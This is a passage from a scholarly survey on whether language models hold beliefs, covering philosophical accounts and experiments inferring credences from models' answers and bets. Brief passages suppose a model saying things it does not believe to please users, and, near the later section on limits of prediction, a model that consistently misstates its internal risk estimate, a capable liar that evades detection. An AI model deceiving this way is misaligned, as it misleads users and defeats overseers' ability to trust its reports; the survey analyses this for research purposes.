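In the flat-Earth case, the model's output while in character violates the first and third conditions. But a request to play a part is not evidence about the Earth's shape, and the exception for actors seems to apply. The model still believes* that the Earth is round if it says so again after the role-play ends and relies on this fact whenever a serious question comes up. If it kept denying that the Earth is round, the belief* would be gone, or at least patchy.

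### The best interpretation of behaviour

Dennett's interpretationism makes successful prediction the test of belief. Donald Davidson's version starts with an interpreter who does not know the speaker's language. The interpreter has to work out at the same time what the speaker's words mean and what the speaker believes. The interpreter can do this only by assuming that the speaker is mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining.

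Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together. To explain why a walker leaves without an umbrella, for example, an onlooker has to attribute both a belief, such as that it won't rain, and a desire, such as to stay dry. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, quote Robert Stalnaker's version, which many who define belief by dispositions share: a person believes P if they are inclined to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if P and their other beliefs were true. On this account, a system's internal processes matter only through their effects on its behaviour.

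Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply the idea in *AI Wellbeing* to Smallville, a simulated town from 2023 whose residents were language models with stored text memories. One resident's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. This resident met all the others, invited them, asked what activities they would like and worked their suggestions into the plan. An observer who ignored this goal would see a long list of conversations with little to connect them.

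In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) reach interpretationism through a different argument. A photocopier can pass on names that people have already given, but a language model can also make up a name for something new, such as part of a picture it has just drawn with text characters. Naming a thing seems to require an intention to refer to it. If attributing beliefs and intentions gives the most tractable explanation of what the model does, an interpretationist can say that the model has them.

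Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat to this approach is instability. A small change in a prompt can change a model's behaviour so much that its outputs no longer seem to serve any one goal. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent, so that an agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another agent is writing. Alternatively, all the outputs might serve a single goal, such as pleasing the user, in which case the model sometimes says things it does not believe.

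The first reply does not help with the flat-Earth case, because both statements come from one conversation. The second fits it well. An interpreter who attributes to the model a belief that the Earth is round and a desire to do as the user asks can explain both statements, and can predict that the model will stop pretending when asked. An interpreter who thinks the model changed its mind has to explain why a request alone was enough to change it.

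The model's actions could overturn this conclusion. Suppose the model, still in character, has to work out the fuel needed for a flight from Santiago to Sydney. On a globe the distance is about 11,000 kilometres, but on the usual flat-Earth map, with the North Pole in the middle, it is more than twice that. If the model orders fuel for the shorter trip, it is acting as if the Earth were round, whatever its character says.

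Goldstein and Levinstein do not think the evidence about action is decisive yet. Coding agents that make a plan, test their work and revise the plan when something fails look like natural candidates for having beliefs and desires. But their goals come from a user's instructions, and pretraining, later training and prompts all shape their behaviour with no clear order of priority.

### A state inside the system

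Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske define a belief that P as an internal state that represents P and has the right causal role. Two systems that behave identically could therefore differ in whether they believe anything. Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions that philosophers have proposed for representation and argue that language models meet each of them to some degree.

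Under one definition, an internal state has to carry information about the world and affect what the system does to count as a belief. The main example is a small transformer that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers could read the position on the board from the model's activations, and editing those activations changed its next move.

The effects should also resemble ordinary reasoning. When people judge whether an object is a mop, its shape and how someone uses it matter more than what its maker intended. GPT-4's judgments followed the same pattern in an experiment with short stories that varied these facts.

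A fourth condition is that relations among the states mirror relations among the things they represent, as on a map. Researchers gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, examples of small grids labelled with northerly or easterly directions. It could then label grids that called for south or west, and it could still label grids correctly when the researchers rotated the whole set.

Finally, some selective process has to give the state the function of representing something. In animals this process is evolution, and in language models it is training. Training adjusts weights in whichever direction reduces error, whereas mutation is random. Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why this difference should matter, since both processes keep what works.

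The best-known objection is that a system trained on text has never encountered anything the text is about. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns to imitate one islander's small talk, but when the other islander describes a new catapult, the octopus does not know what a catapult is.

Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about the octopus, but they do not think that representation requires direct contact. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this text causes a model's activations, so cats still cause the activations indirectly. Even a causal chain from the thing to its representation may not be necessary. A barometer reading represents a coming storm although neither causes the other, because a drop in pressure causes both. A capable reader could also form hypotheses about what sort of world would produce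 the text, as scientists do about things too small to see. Many models now also take in images, so the objection in its original form does not apply to them.

These replies make it plausible that models represent the world, but representing a claim is not the same as believing it. To write a flat-Earther's lines, a model has to represent a flat Earth, just as a reader of a novel represents its plot. Goldstein and Levinstein mention that belief might also require the model to somehow tag claims as true or false and use the tags to work out what to write. They regard it as unsettled whether models do this.

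A representationalist therefore cannot settle the flat-Earth case from the conversation. A researcher would have to find the tag and track it through the role-play. If the tag still marked "the Earth is round" as true while the character denied it, the model would still hold that belief. If the tag changed to match the character's claim, it might only record what the current speaker would say.

### Four conditions for a belief-like state

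Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose conditions that such a tag should meet. They look inside the model partly because the usual ways of getting people to reveal their credences rely on rewards. Suppose someone announces a credence *x* in a claim and receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it is true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false. If their real credence is *p*, their expected payment is

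$$p\,[1-(1-x)^2] + (1-p)\,[1-x^2]$$

The derivative with respect to *x* is 2(*p* − *x*), so the payment is highest when *x* = *p*, and a person who wants money should be honest. A language model cannot collect the money and may not want it, but researchers can read and change every number it computes.

The first condition is accuracy. The state should mostly be right on subjects where the model's training should have made it right. A state that only indicates whether a sentence is about Paris fails, because it has the same value for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain". Herrmann and Levinstein require truth rather than reasonableness because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well, and because truth is easier to check. But accuracy alone doesn't identify a belief. In any set of sentences about settled facts, the true ones are also the ones easy to verify online,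 and the state might be tracking that instead.

Coherence requires the state to be roughly consistent, to stay the same when a sentence is rephrased, and to extend to combinations of sentences. A state fails if it marks "Seven is larger than two" as true and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" as false. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model's credences in the two possibilities should add up to 1. Other properties also pass this test, so coherence is not enough without the other conditions.

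Uniformity means that one method of reading the state works for every subject. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example of a failure, one direction in the activations separates true from false sentences about cities, and a nearly perpendicular one does so for plants. Such a model would still track the truth in a piecemeal way. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, since people could not use separate directions for known subjects to find out what the model believes about a new one. Early probing studies gave some weak evidence against uniformity.

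The last condition, use, requires that the state help determine the output in the way a belief should. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper or an apple into the rain, and a researcher alters the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it reads as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the state, but if it still recommends the umbrella for the same reason, the state fails the condition.

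A follower of Dennett or Stalnaker could object that none of this is necessary for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein agree that many accounts do without internal states. They defend their focus on internal states on the grounds that behaviour offers little evidence about language models, while the models' internals are completely open to inspection. The second reason still holds, but the first has weakened since 2024, when they could write that models do not engage in long-term planning. Agents now carry out long tasks, and their choices along the way provide much more evidence.

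The four conditions apply to a state at one moment, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how it should change over time. They mention the standard Bayesian rule, under which a believer who learns E replaces each old credence with the old credence conditional on E. A request to play a flat-Earther is evidence about what the user wants, not about the Earth's shape, so a credence about the Earth's shape that followed the rule would not change. A state that changed during the role-play would also become less accurate on a subject the model has every reason to get right. A state that stayed the same could still meet the use condition, because the model, like a liar, has to keep track of the facts to know which ones to deny.

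### Full attribution and attempts to debunk it

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever attribute far more to language models, on much more ordinary evidence. As Millière and Buckner summarise it, *Going Whole Hog* (2025) starts from the fact that people constantly and literally say that a model answered their question. People reliably recognise answers from each other, so they have good initial grounds for recognising them from models. Answering, the argument goes, is a coherent action only for someone with beliefs and intentions, which presuppose other mental states. Anyone who accepts that the model answered should therefore accept that it has all of these states. Cappelen and Dever take no position on consciousness.

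An ordinary observer of the flat-Earth conversation would probably say the model answered the first question and then pretended. Someone pretending that the Earth is flat normally doesn't believe it, so the model would still believe the Earth is round.

One objection is that people are too quick to attribute mental states such as belief to machines. Some users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966, thought it understood them. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) accept that evidence can overturn such attributions. They examine two common arguments against attributing mental states to language models and find neither decisive.

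One objection is that a model's success is fragile. A student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but only guesses on everyone else's has probably not learned arithmetic, and a model that fails when a problem is slightly reworded may not have the ability it seemed to have. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure can have other causes. Models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. People also fail in patterned ways. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, forgetting that it was Noah. Models made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a surgeon cannot operate on a boy because "that boy is my son". They answered that the surgeon was his mother even when the riddle stated that his mother had just died. Given these parallels, a single failure is weak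 evidence that a model lacks an ability. The parallels would not explain away failure almost everywhere, and Grzankowski and colleagues do not claim that they would.

The other debunking strategy appeals to how a model came about or how it works. The argument is that if a model only predicts the next token, there is no need to mention beliefs. Some readers drew this conclusion from *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022). Grzankowski and colleagues point out that the argument works only if the explanation without beliefs competes with the one that uses them, and is better. People's behaviour can also be explained in terms of neurons, but few take this to show that people have no beliefs. And "it predicts the next token" is equally true of a model that says the Earth is round and one that says it is a cube, so it doesn't help predict which answer a model will give.

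Another version of the argument is that models have the wrong kind of history, because their training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. The reply is that learning from people's ratings of responses may well teach a model to represent what people think and want. It is hard to show that this did not happen.

Grzankowski and colleagues defend the modest conclusion that people may attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to a language model if it meets the conditions of a plausible, undemanding account of these states and they make clear that they are using that account. Their example is "F-belief", named after Fodor, an internal state with the right content and causal role. A critic could object that this makes the claim trivial, since almost anything has beliefs under a weak enough definition. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that F-belief is a real mental kind that humans share,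 even if human belief involves much more. Whether the flat-Earth player has an F-belief depends on its internal states, as it would for any representationalist.

They urge more caution about consciousness. Models learn from text full of human reports of experience, and this alone could plausibly explain why models produce such reports. Training on human text is a weaker reason to doubt that models have beliefs. A model can write about pain without feeling any, but it cannot keep answering questions about the Earth correctly, including new ones, unless something in it carries the information.

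### Who would hold the belief

So far "the model" has meant whatever has the belief, which could be the weights, an instance or a persona. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a believer must be able to revise a belief in response to strong evidence against it. An instance can do this, because new text in the prompt changes its activations and its answers, but the weights alone cannot, because they stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that the weights store standing representations, like the things people know but are not currently thinking about, and that the activations are representations in current use.

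In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers also locates the states in the conversation. He argues that people are talking to a virtual entity tied to the conversation's thread of memory, not to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. He compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which employees have separate memories for work and home. Two chats running on the same weights would then involve two entities, even if the two agree about everything.

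Chalmers calls these entities quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, whether or not it really believes anything. Quasi-belief is a more cautious term than belief*, which leaves open only whether consciousness is present.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA could be said to have a quasi-desire to know more about the person it was talking to, although the difference between ELIZA and a language model does not feel like one of degree. Congdon thinks philosophers will eventually have to determine whether a model's beliefs are real. An interpretationist can exclude ELIZA with Dennett's rule that mental terms must explain a system better than its design does. ELIZA followed a short list of rules for turning a user's sentences into questions,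 and anyone who has the list can predict its replies without mentioning desires. No comparable list exists for a language model. Dennett's rule therefore answers the objection about ELIZA, but it does not settle whether a model's beliefs are real, a question that the prefix "quasi-" is meant to postpone.

Some systems keep stored text beyond a single conversation. For the simulated residents of Smallville, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidate for a belief is a sentence in the agent's stored memory, together with the program that retrieves it. On this view, the believer is the whole system of model, program and files, and the sentence would remain if the operator installed a different language model.

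The flat-Earther persona believes that the Earth is flat in the way that characters in novels believe things. By the same reasoning, everything a model says might be role-play, including the first answer, which came from the character of a helpful assistant. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) argues that this comparison is incomplete, because role-play usually presupposes a player. An actor who plays a flat-Earther has his own view about the Earth's shape. Shevlin prefers to treat language models as minimal agents whose belief-like states come in degrees and along several dimensions, so calling them believers does not equate them with people.

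The table uses the simpler description, which attributes to the instance the belief that the Earth is round and treats the character's belief that it is flat as part of the fiction. Someone who thinks that there are only personas could instead say, without contradiction, that the assistant holds the first belief and the character holds the second. But this leaves out that the same instance produces both the assistant and the character, drawing on the same information and text, and can return to the assistant's answer when the user ends the game.

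| Definition | What decides the case | Verdict while the model plays the flat-Earther |
|---|---|---|
| Superficialism about full belief | Dispositions to act, think and have experiences | At best an in-between believer, unless it is conscious |
| Belief* | Dispositions in behaviour, inside and outside the game | Believes* the Earth is round, if its usual answers return afterwards |
| Interpretationism | The beliefs and desires that make most sense of its behaviour | Believes the Earth is round and wants to play along |
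| Representationalism, including F-belief | An internal state with the right content and causal role | Undecided until researchers find the state and follow it |
| The four conditions | Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use of such a state | Undecided; a state that switches with the character loses accuracy |
| Full attribution | What people would ordinarily say it is doing | Believes the Earth is round and is pretending |
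| Quasi-belief | How an interpreter can read behaviour in one conversation | Quasi-believes the Earth is round; real belief left open |

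## Inferring a belief from a model's answers and choices

Several of these definitions base belief on how well it explains behaviour, but they do not include a way to measure that. The flat-Earth conversation contains only two statements, and many explanations would fit them. A proper test needs many questions whose answers all depend on the same belief, and a way to score how well that belief predicts the answers.

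Early tests checked whether a model's answers were consistent with each other. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a model's answers stayed the same when questions were rephrased, and whether a model that accepted "A viper is a vertebrate" also accepted "A viper has a brain". The models tested had only about 100 million weights and gave consistent answers to rephrased questions less than 70 percent of the time.

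But people are inconsistent too. Someone may put the chance of rain at 60 percent, then at 70 percent an hour later, and still have a belief about the weather. Smolin and Wilder therefore treat a belief as a hidden quantity that each answer measures with some error, much as examiners infer a pupil's ability from a set of answers.

### One hidden number

Suppose the question is whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. Smolin and Wilder assume that for each patient there is a number *z* between 0 and 1 that represents the model's credence that the patient has the disease. Researchers don't observe *z*, only the model's answers to a series of prompts. The method assumes that the answers are independent of each other once *z* is fixed, so any correlation between them must come from *z*.

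The rule for yes-or-no choices uses log odds. The log odds, or logit, of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 0 when *p* is 0.5, about 0.41 when *p* is 0.6 and about −0.69 when *p* is one third. The probability that the model answers "yes" to prompt *j* is then

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

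Here *β_j* sets how sharply the choice responds to the credence, and *α_j* sets how readily the model says yes. The model's decision threshold for that prompt is the value of *z* at which the two answers are equally likely, which is where logit(*z*) = −*α_j*/*β_j*.

When a prompt asks for a probability, the number that the model writes follows a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1:

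$$a_j \mid z \sim \text{Beta}\big(z\phi,\ (1-z)\phi\big)$$

This distribution has mean *z*, and a larger *φ* makes it narrower. For example, if *z* is 0.6 and *φ* is 23, the stated probabilities average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The equation also puts *z* on the probability scale. Without it, *z* could still be used to rank patients by risk, but a value of 0.6 would not mean a 60 percent risk.

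The rules must be this simple for the test to be informative, because a single number can encode any behaviour if the rule for reading it is unrestricted. For example, *z* could be a decimal whose digits are the model's yes-or-no answers, written as ones and zeros, with each rule reading off one digit. Predicting answers not used in the fit would expose that trick, but an unrestricted rule could still fit a regular pattern unrelated to belief, such as screening patients at low and high risk but none in between. Requiring *β_j* to be positive excludes such patterns, because a higher credence must then always make "yes" more likely. In a blog post on "LLM psychology", Wilder points out that a perfectly predictable system need not have beliefs, and that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences would rationalise any behaviour.

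Smolin and Wilder also tried two looser versions of the rule. The first allowed bends in the curve, and the second used two hidden numbers instead of one. Neither predicted noticeably better, so the simple rule seems to lose little accuracy.

### Sixteen questions about each case

The study covers three domains with 500 cases in each. The medical cases are profiles from a US health survey, such as a 70-year-old man with no history of hypertension or diabetes. The second domain is Werewolf, a game in which a few players secretly play werewolves and the rest try to identify them. The model read what one player could see and judged whether another player was a werewolf. In the third domain, the model read the materials of a social-science survey experiment and judged whether one group's average response would be higher than the other's.

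For each case, the researchers sent the model 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the event was: as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as one of five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these left the standard to the model, for instance by asking whether to screen the patient for kidney disease. The remaining 12 presented four standards in three framings:

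| Stated threshold | Cost of a missed case, relative to a false alarm | Bet that loses 1 point if the event does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Act at 33.3% or more | 2 times | Wins 2 points |
| Act at 20% or more | 4 times | Wins 4 points |
| Act at 10% or more | 9 times | Wins 9 points |
| Act at 5% or more | 19 times | Wins 19 points |

The three prompts in each row call for the same choice from anyone who simply maximises expected points.

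The researchers tested nine models, from Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. For each model and domain, they estimated *α*, *β* and *φ* from about two thirds of the cases and set aside a fifth for testing. In the test cases, they inferred *z* from some of the answers and then predicted the others.

### How well one number predicted the rest

In the main test, Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions ranked correctly. Guessing would score 0.5. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers.

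Scores broadly rose with general capability, and less capable models scored much lower. Weak models said yes more often when *z* was higher, but the relationship was loose. Strong models came close to switching from no to yes at a single value of *z*.

An observer who has already seen how a model answers one kind of bet may have learned only a habit that applies to that bet. To test for something more general, Smolin and Wilder fitted a rule with the same *α* and *β* for every framing, in which only the threshold *τ_j* that the prompt calls for changes:

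$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha + \beta\,[\operatorname{logit}(z) - \operatorname{logit}(\tau_j)]$$

They fitted this rule to two framings and predicted the third, did the same with the three domains, and then did both at once. For the strongest models, concordance stayed close to 1 and the predictions accounted for about 60 to 80 percent of the variation. For weak models, accuracy dropped considerably. This is better evidence of belief than the main test, because knowing what a person believes also helps predict what they will do in situations where they haven't been observed before.

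An observer hardly needs the whole procedure for a strong model. A single stated probability gave more than 90 percent of the above-chance concordance that the researchers got by using every answer except the one they were predicting. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary.

### A declined bet

Suppose a model puts a patient's chance of kidney disease at 60 percent, then declines a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not. At probability *p*, the bet gains 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 points on average, so it is worth taking whenever *p* is above 1/3. By declining at 0.6, the model gives up an average gain of 0.8 points. It seems not to believe its own estimate, or to have no belief about the disease at all.

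We can't tell from one refusal whether that is right. The next table shows how often three imaginary models would accept this bet, calculated with the equation for yes-or-no choices. Two of them respond sharply to their credence (*β* = 4) but have different thresholds, and the third barely responds to its credence (*β* = 0.1).

| Credence *z* | Threshold at 1/3 | Threshold at 0.7 | Barely responds to *z* |
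|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6% | under 1% | 13% |
| 0.4 | 76% | 1% | 14% |
| 0.6 | 99% | 15% | 15% |
| 0.8 | over 99% | 90% | 16% |

At a credence of 0.6, the model with the high threshold and the unresponsive model both decline about 85 times in 100. At 0.8, the model with the high threshold usually accepts, so its credence does guide its choice, although its threshold is higher than the odds require. The unresponsive model still declines almost as often when it is likely to win. If its other answers were also unrelated to each other, there would be no belief to infer.

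A threshold of 0.7 could reflect a dislike of losing. A gambler would be indifferent at 0.7 if losing a point mattered 4.67 times as much as winning one, because 0.7 × 2 = 0.3 × 4.67. The same gambler should accept the bet that wins 19 points at any credence above about 0.2. If a model's threshold stayed at 0.7 for that bet too, the model would not be taking the payoffs into account. Varying the payoffs therefore helps distinguish an unusual preference from a failure to follow the prompt.

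Smolin and Wilder compared the thresholds that Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra used with those the prompts called for. Terra's were the closest and varied little with the framing. The weaker models used different thresholds for prompts that called for the same choice, and often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision without one. Smolin and Wilder do not call this irrational, since risk aversion could explain it. They suggest that weaker models do have degrees of belief but may not hold them as probabilities. If so, a model that gives a probability of 60 percent but declines a bet that this probability would justify is not necessarily contradicting itself, because both responses could be rough expressions of the same state.

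### Opinions that form during reasoning

The models wrote out their reasoning before each answer, so two answers about the same patient could differ because the reasoning differed. To measure this effect, Smolin and Wilder gave 30 cases from each domain to Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, without being asked to settle on a number. The researchers then asked for a probability five times per piece, starting from the end of the reasoning each time, which gave 750 answers per model and domain.

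Typically, about half of the variation among answers about the same case was associated with which reasoning text they followed. In a further experiment, the researchers asked all 16 questions after each of 20 reasoning texts. Answers generally predicted each other better, sometimes much better, if they followed the same text, but answers that followed a different text about the same case were still useful predictors.

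What "the model" believes about a patient therefore depends partly on the weights and partly on the particular instance. Instances with the same weights tend to have similar opinions, but each can move away from the others as it writes. The experiment does not show how much of an instance's opinion comes from the text alone. A page that ends by calling the disease unlikely would probably lead a different model to produce a low number too, and Smolin and Wilder did not give one model's reasoning to another.

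### When stated confidence and action diverge

Other researchers have found models that act against their stated confidence. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B, on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They measured the probability each model gave an event, either by asking for a number or by comparing the probabilities of the tokens for "true" and "false". In a separate conversation, they had the model bet on the event at the market's odds. A model that gives an event a 60 percent chance when the market gives it 45 should bet on "yes". No model's bets matched its own estimates more than 79 percent of the time, and the GPT models often bet against theirs in a majority of cases.

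Given a fair coin and skewed odds, the stronger models, GPT-4o and both Gemini models, placed exactly the best bet. Pal and colleagues also tested less artificial choices. In one experiment, models could use a search tool if they were unsure of an answer. In another, a user told them that their answer was wrong. Most models searched more when they were less confident and stuck to their answers more when they were more confident, but there were many exceptions. In the second experiment, the rank correlation between confidence and sticking to the answer was 0.84 for GPT-4o but only 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

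The betting experiment differs from Smolin and Wilder's in ways that could account for the apparent contradiction between their results. Its prompt showed the model the market's probability, told it to form its own estimate, and required a bet even if the model saw no advantage. When the model's estimate is close to the market's, a slight difference in reasoning is enough to reverse the bet.

But chance differences in reasoning cannot fully explain why the models' bets disagreed with their stated estimates, because the bets agreed with each other. The direction of a model's bets was much the same whether the researchers told it to maximise money or the logarithm of money, with a correlation of about 90 percent. Something in the betting prompt may therefore have pushed the bets consistently. The only worked example in the sample prompt that Pal and colleagues print is a bet on "yes". They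 leave open whether their measures of confidence missed the credence behind the bets or the models had no stable credence.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, used tests that require no assumption about how much a model values each outcome. One test, sufficiency, checks whether the stated probability contains everything the model's choice reveals about the patient. Suppose a model gives many patients a 30 percent chance of heart disease but diagnoses it in only some of them. If the patients it diagnoses are ill more often than the others, its choices contain information missing from its stated probability. The other test checks whether the choices shift steadily towards a diagnosis as the stated probability rises.

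The researchers gave four diagnostic tasks to GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, and let each model diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test, but mostly by small margins. Adding a model's choice to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 15 percent on average for Llama, and by 5 or 6 percent for the others. In nine combinations, the choices clearly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. In six, the results were compatible with no movement between some levels of stated probability, and in one, Llama on childhood fever, the choices moved in the wrong direction. Good results on these tests did not indicate whether a model obeyed the probability axioms.

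Smolin and Wilder ran their own sufficiency test, using the inferred *z* in place of the stated probability. For highly capable models, the average violation was below 5 percent of the event's base rate. Their test was easier to pass, however, because they had inferred *z* partly from the decisions.

Stated confidence and choice agree much better when both appear in one reply. In Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, models considered nine coding contracts in a row, each paying a dollar for correct code and costing a dollar for incorrect code. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Nearly all decisions were consistent with accepting when the stated chance exceeded a threshold that varied with the model's earnings so far. The models were risk averse, so they required better than even odds.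 They still made many poor choices because they overestimated their ability. The stated chance was already in the context when the model wrote its decision, so part of the agreement may come from the model continuing its own text consistently.

In these studies, the stakes in each decision task were fixed or varied only a little. Wang, Zhou and colleagues varied them widely in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026). A correct answer earned 1 point, declining to answer earned 0, and a wrong answer lost *λ* points, a penalty stated in the prompt. Answering is worthwhile only when confidence exceeds *λ*/(1 + *λ*), which is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, about 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100.

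The ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V3.2, kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 0.67 at penalties of 10 or more. At a penalty of 10, an answer at that confidence has an expected score of 0.67 − 3.3, or about −2.6. GPT-5-mini's choices matched its stated confidence only 26 percent of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. A simple program that applied the formula to stated confidence would have avoided most of GPT-5-mini's losses.

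This threshold does not move, but that does not show that the models lack credences. Their stated confidence held steady as the penalty rose and still helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues accept that a model's real confidence might fit its choices better than its stated confidence does, but they suspect that training has given models a strong habit of answering.

Such a habit would also explain why the strongest model in Smolin and Wilder's study could follow the odds. Those prompts asked about a patient, a player or a survey, and either choice counted as a complete answer. They also called for thresholds between 5 and 33 percent, far below the levels where Wang and colleagues found the largest losses. Both studies tested DeepSeek V3.2, but the published threshold plots cover three other models, so a direct comparison is not possible. The evidence suggests only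 that capable models' choices usually follow their stated probabilities when the question is about something outside the model, but adjust badly to the stakes when the model is choosing whether to answer.

It is also unclear what a model's stated confidence measures. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models answer a question, report their confidence, and then either commit to the answer or abstain. The reported confidence was more closely related to that choice than to whether the answer was right. Decision theorists could accept such a number as a credence, since a credence has to guide action and can be badly wrong. Anyone who requires beliefs to be accurate on familiar subjects would need more evidence before calling it a belief.

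### What successful prediction leaves open

A spreadsheet could pass Smolin and Wilder's test by calculating a risk score from a patient's age and medical history, then comparing the score with the threshold to answer each prompt. That one hidden number would predict everything the spreadsheet did, yet few people would say it believed the patient was ill. An interpretationist can deny that the spreadsheet has beliefs for the same reason as with ELIZA, since its formula already predicts every answer. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything. They claim only that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting what capable models do.

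The test would also miss consistent deception. If a model represented a risk as 60 percent but always stated and acted on 10 percent, the inferred *z* would be about 0.1. Yamin and colleagues concede the same about their own tests. A model that passes them behaves like some nearly rational agent who holds the stated belief, which is closer to failing to refute the statement than to proving it. This seriously limits the use of inferred beliefs to detect lies, because a capable liar has good reason to keep its answers and choices consistent.

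The results cover single decisions about binary events. Smolin and Wilder say that other kinds of task still need testing, and they warn against assuming that models form beliefs or respond to evidence by the same mechanisms as people. Their method starts from answers that a model has already given, so it can estimate that the model's credence in kidney disease is 0.6, but it cannot show how the patient's age and medical history produced that number.

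## Belief as a probability over latent concepts

Several research groups have used Bayes' rule to explain how a prompt produces a credence. In their view, a language model's belief is a probability distribution over latent concepts, such as topics, tasks or personas, and each new piece of text shifts this distribution. This definition starts from what a system needs in order to predict text, unlike the philosophical definitions, which were based on people and then applied to models.

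### Guessing where a text comes from

Pretraining text comes from encyclopedias, court reports, football forums, novels and many other sources, and most passages do not identify their source. The source affects which word is likely to come next. A zoo's newsletter might continue "The keeper fed the" with "penguins", while a match report might continue it with "left back". A network that can infer the kind of document from earlier sentences will predict the next word better, so pretraining rewards this inference even though nobody labels the documents.

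The most useful thing to infer is often who is speaking or acting. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes a story that one of the company's base models completed. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but does not know that he wants it too. The model ended the story with David giving a lukewarm reference. To write such an ending, a network has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda does not know.

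Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used this idea to explain how a model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them with being the first to interpret in-context learning as Bayesian inference. Their example is a prompt that states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". This is surprising because GPT-3 was not explicitly trained to learn from examples, and real documents rarely look like this prompt. But biographies often give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. If the network infers from the two examples that the text follows this pattern, it should predict a nationality after the name.

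In symbols, let *x* be the prompt, *y* a possible continuation and *c* a latent concept. The probability of the continuation is an average over concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid c)\,p(c \mid x)$$

The first factor, *p(y|c)*, is the probability of the continuation if *c* is the right concept. (Strictly, it also depends on the prompt, since "Polish" suits Marie Curie but not Gandhi.) The second factor, *p(c|x)*, is the posterior, and on this proposal it is the model's belief. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior *p(c)* times the likelihood *p(x|c)*, the probability that a source of that kind would have produced the prompt.

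Suppose a model gives a posterior of 0.9 to "this is a list of nationalities" and 0.1 to "this is a list of occupations". If "Polish" has a probability of 0.8 under the first concept and 0.01 under the second, the model should predict it with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.72. The belief is the pair of numbers 0.9 and 0.1. An observer cannot recover them from the 0.72 without knowing the probability of "Polish" under each concept.

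### What Xie and colleagues proved and tested

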